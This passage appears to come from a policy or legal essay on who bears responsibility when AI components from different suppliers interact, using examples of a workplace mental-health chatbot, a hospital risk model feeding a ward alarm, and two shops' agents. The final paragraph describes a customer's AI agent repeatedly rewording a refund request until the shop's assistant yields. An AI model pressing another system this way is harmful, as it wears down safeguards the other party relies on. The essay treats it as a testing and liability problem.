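But harm can arise from the interaction of components that different parties control. In an example from Neumann and Singh, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a model writes a crisis response. The passing complaint ends up in a formal report, even though each component may have worked as its supplier intended.

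Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital. One program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's program uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the risk program recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program is unchanged, but its supplier validated it with the old estimates, so it may now respond too late for some patients. The recalibration probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

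But in both examples, somebody connected the components. The hospital chose to let the risk estimate influence the alarms, so it controls that link even though it controls neither program. The duty to test a combination can therefore fall on whoever creates it, much as one company answers to the regulator for a whole aircraft. The hospital could run the old and new estimates on past patients' records and compare the alarms, but the first supplier would have to announce the update in advance and let the hospital try it. When an agent chooses its own tools, nobody plans each combination, but the integrator still controls which tools the agent can choose from.

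This answer no longer works when two organisations' systems interact by chance. Suppose a customer's own AI agent writes to the shop's assistant and keeps rewording a refund request until it succeeds. The shop controls one agent and the customer's supplier controls the other, but neither chose the combination or can test it fully. The shop can test its assistant against a persistent agent of its own and keep a refund limit in the payment software, but it cannot make the customer's supplier tell it when the other agent changes.
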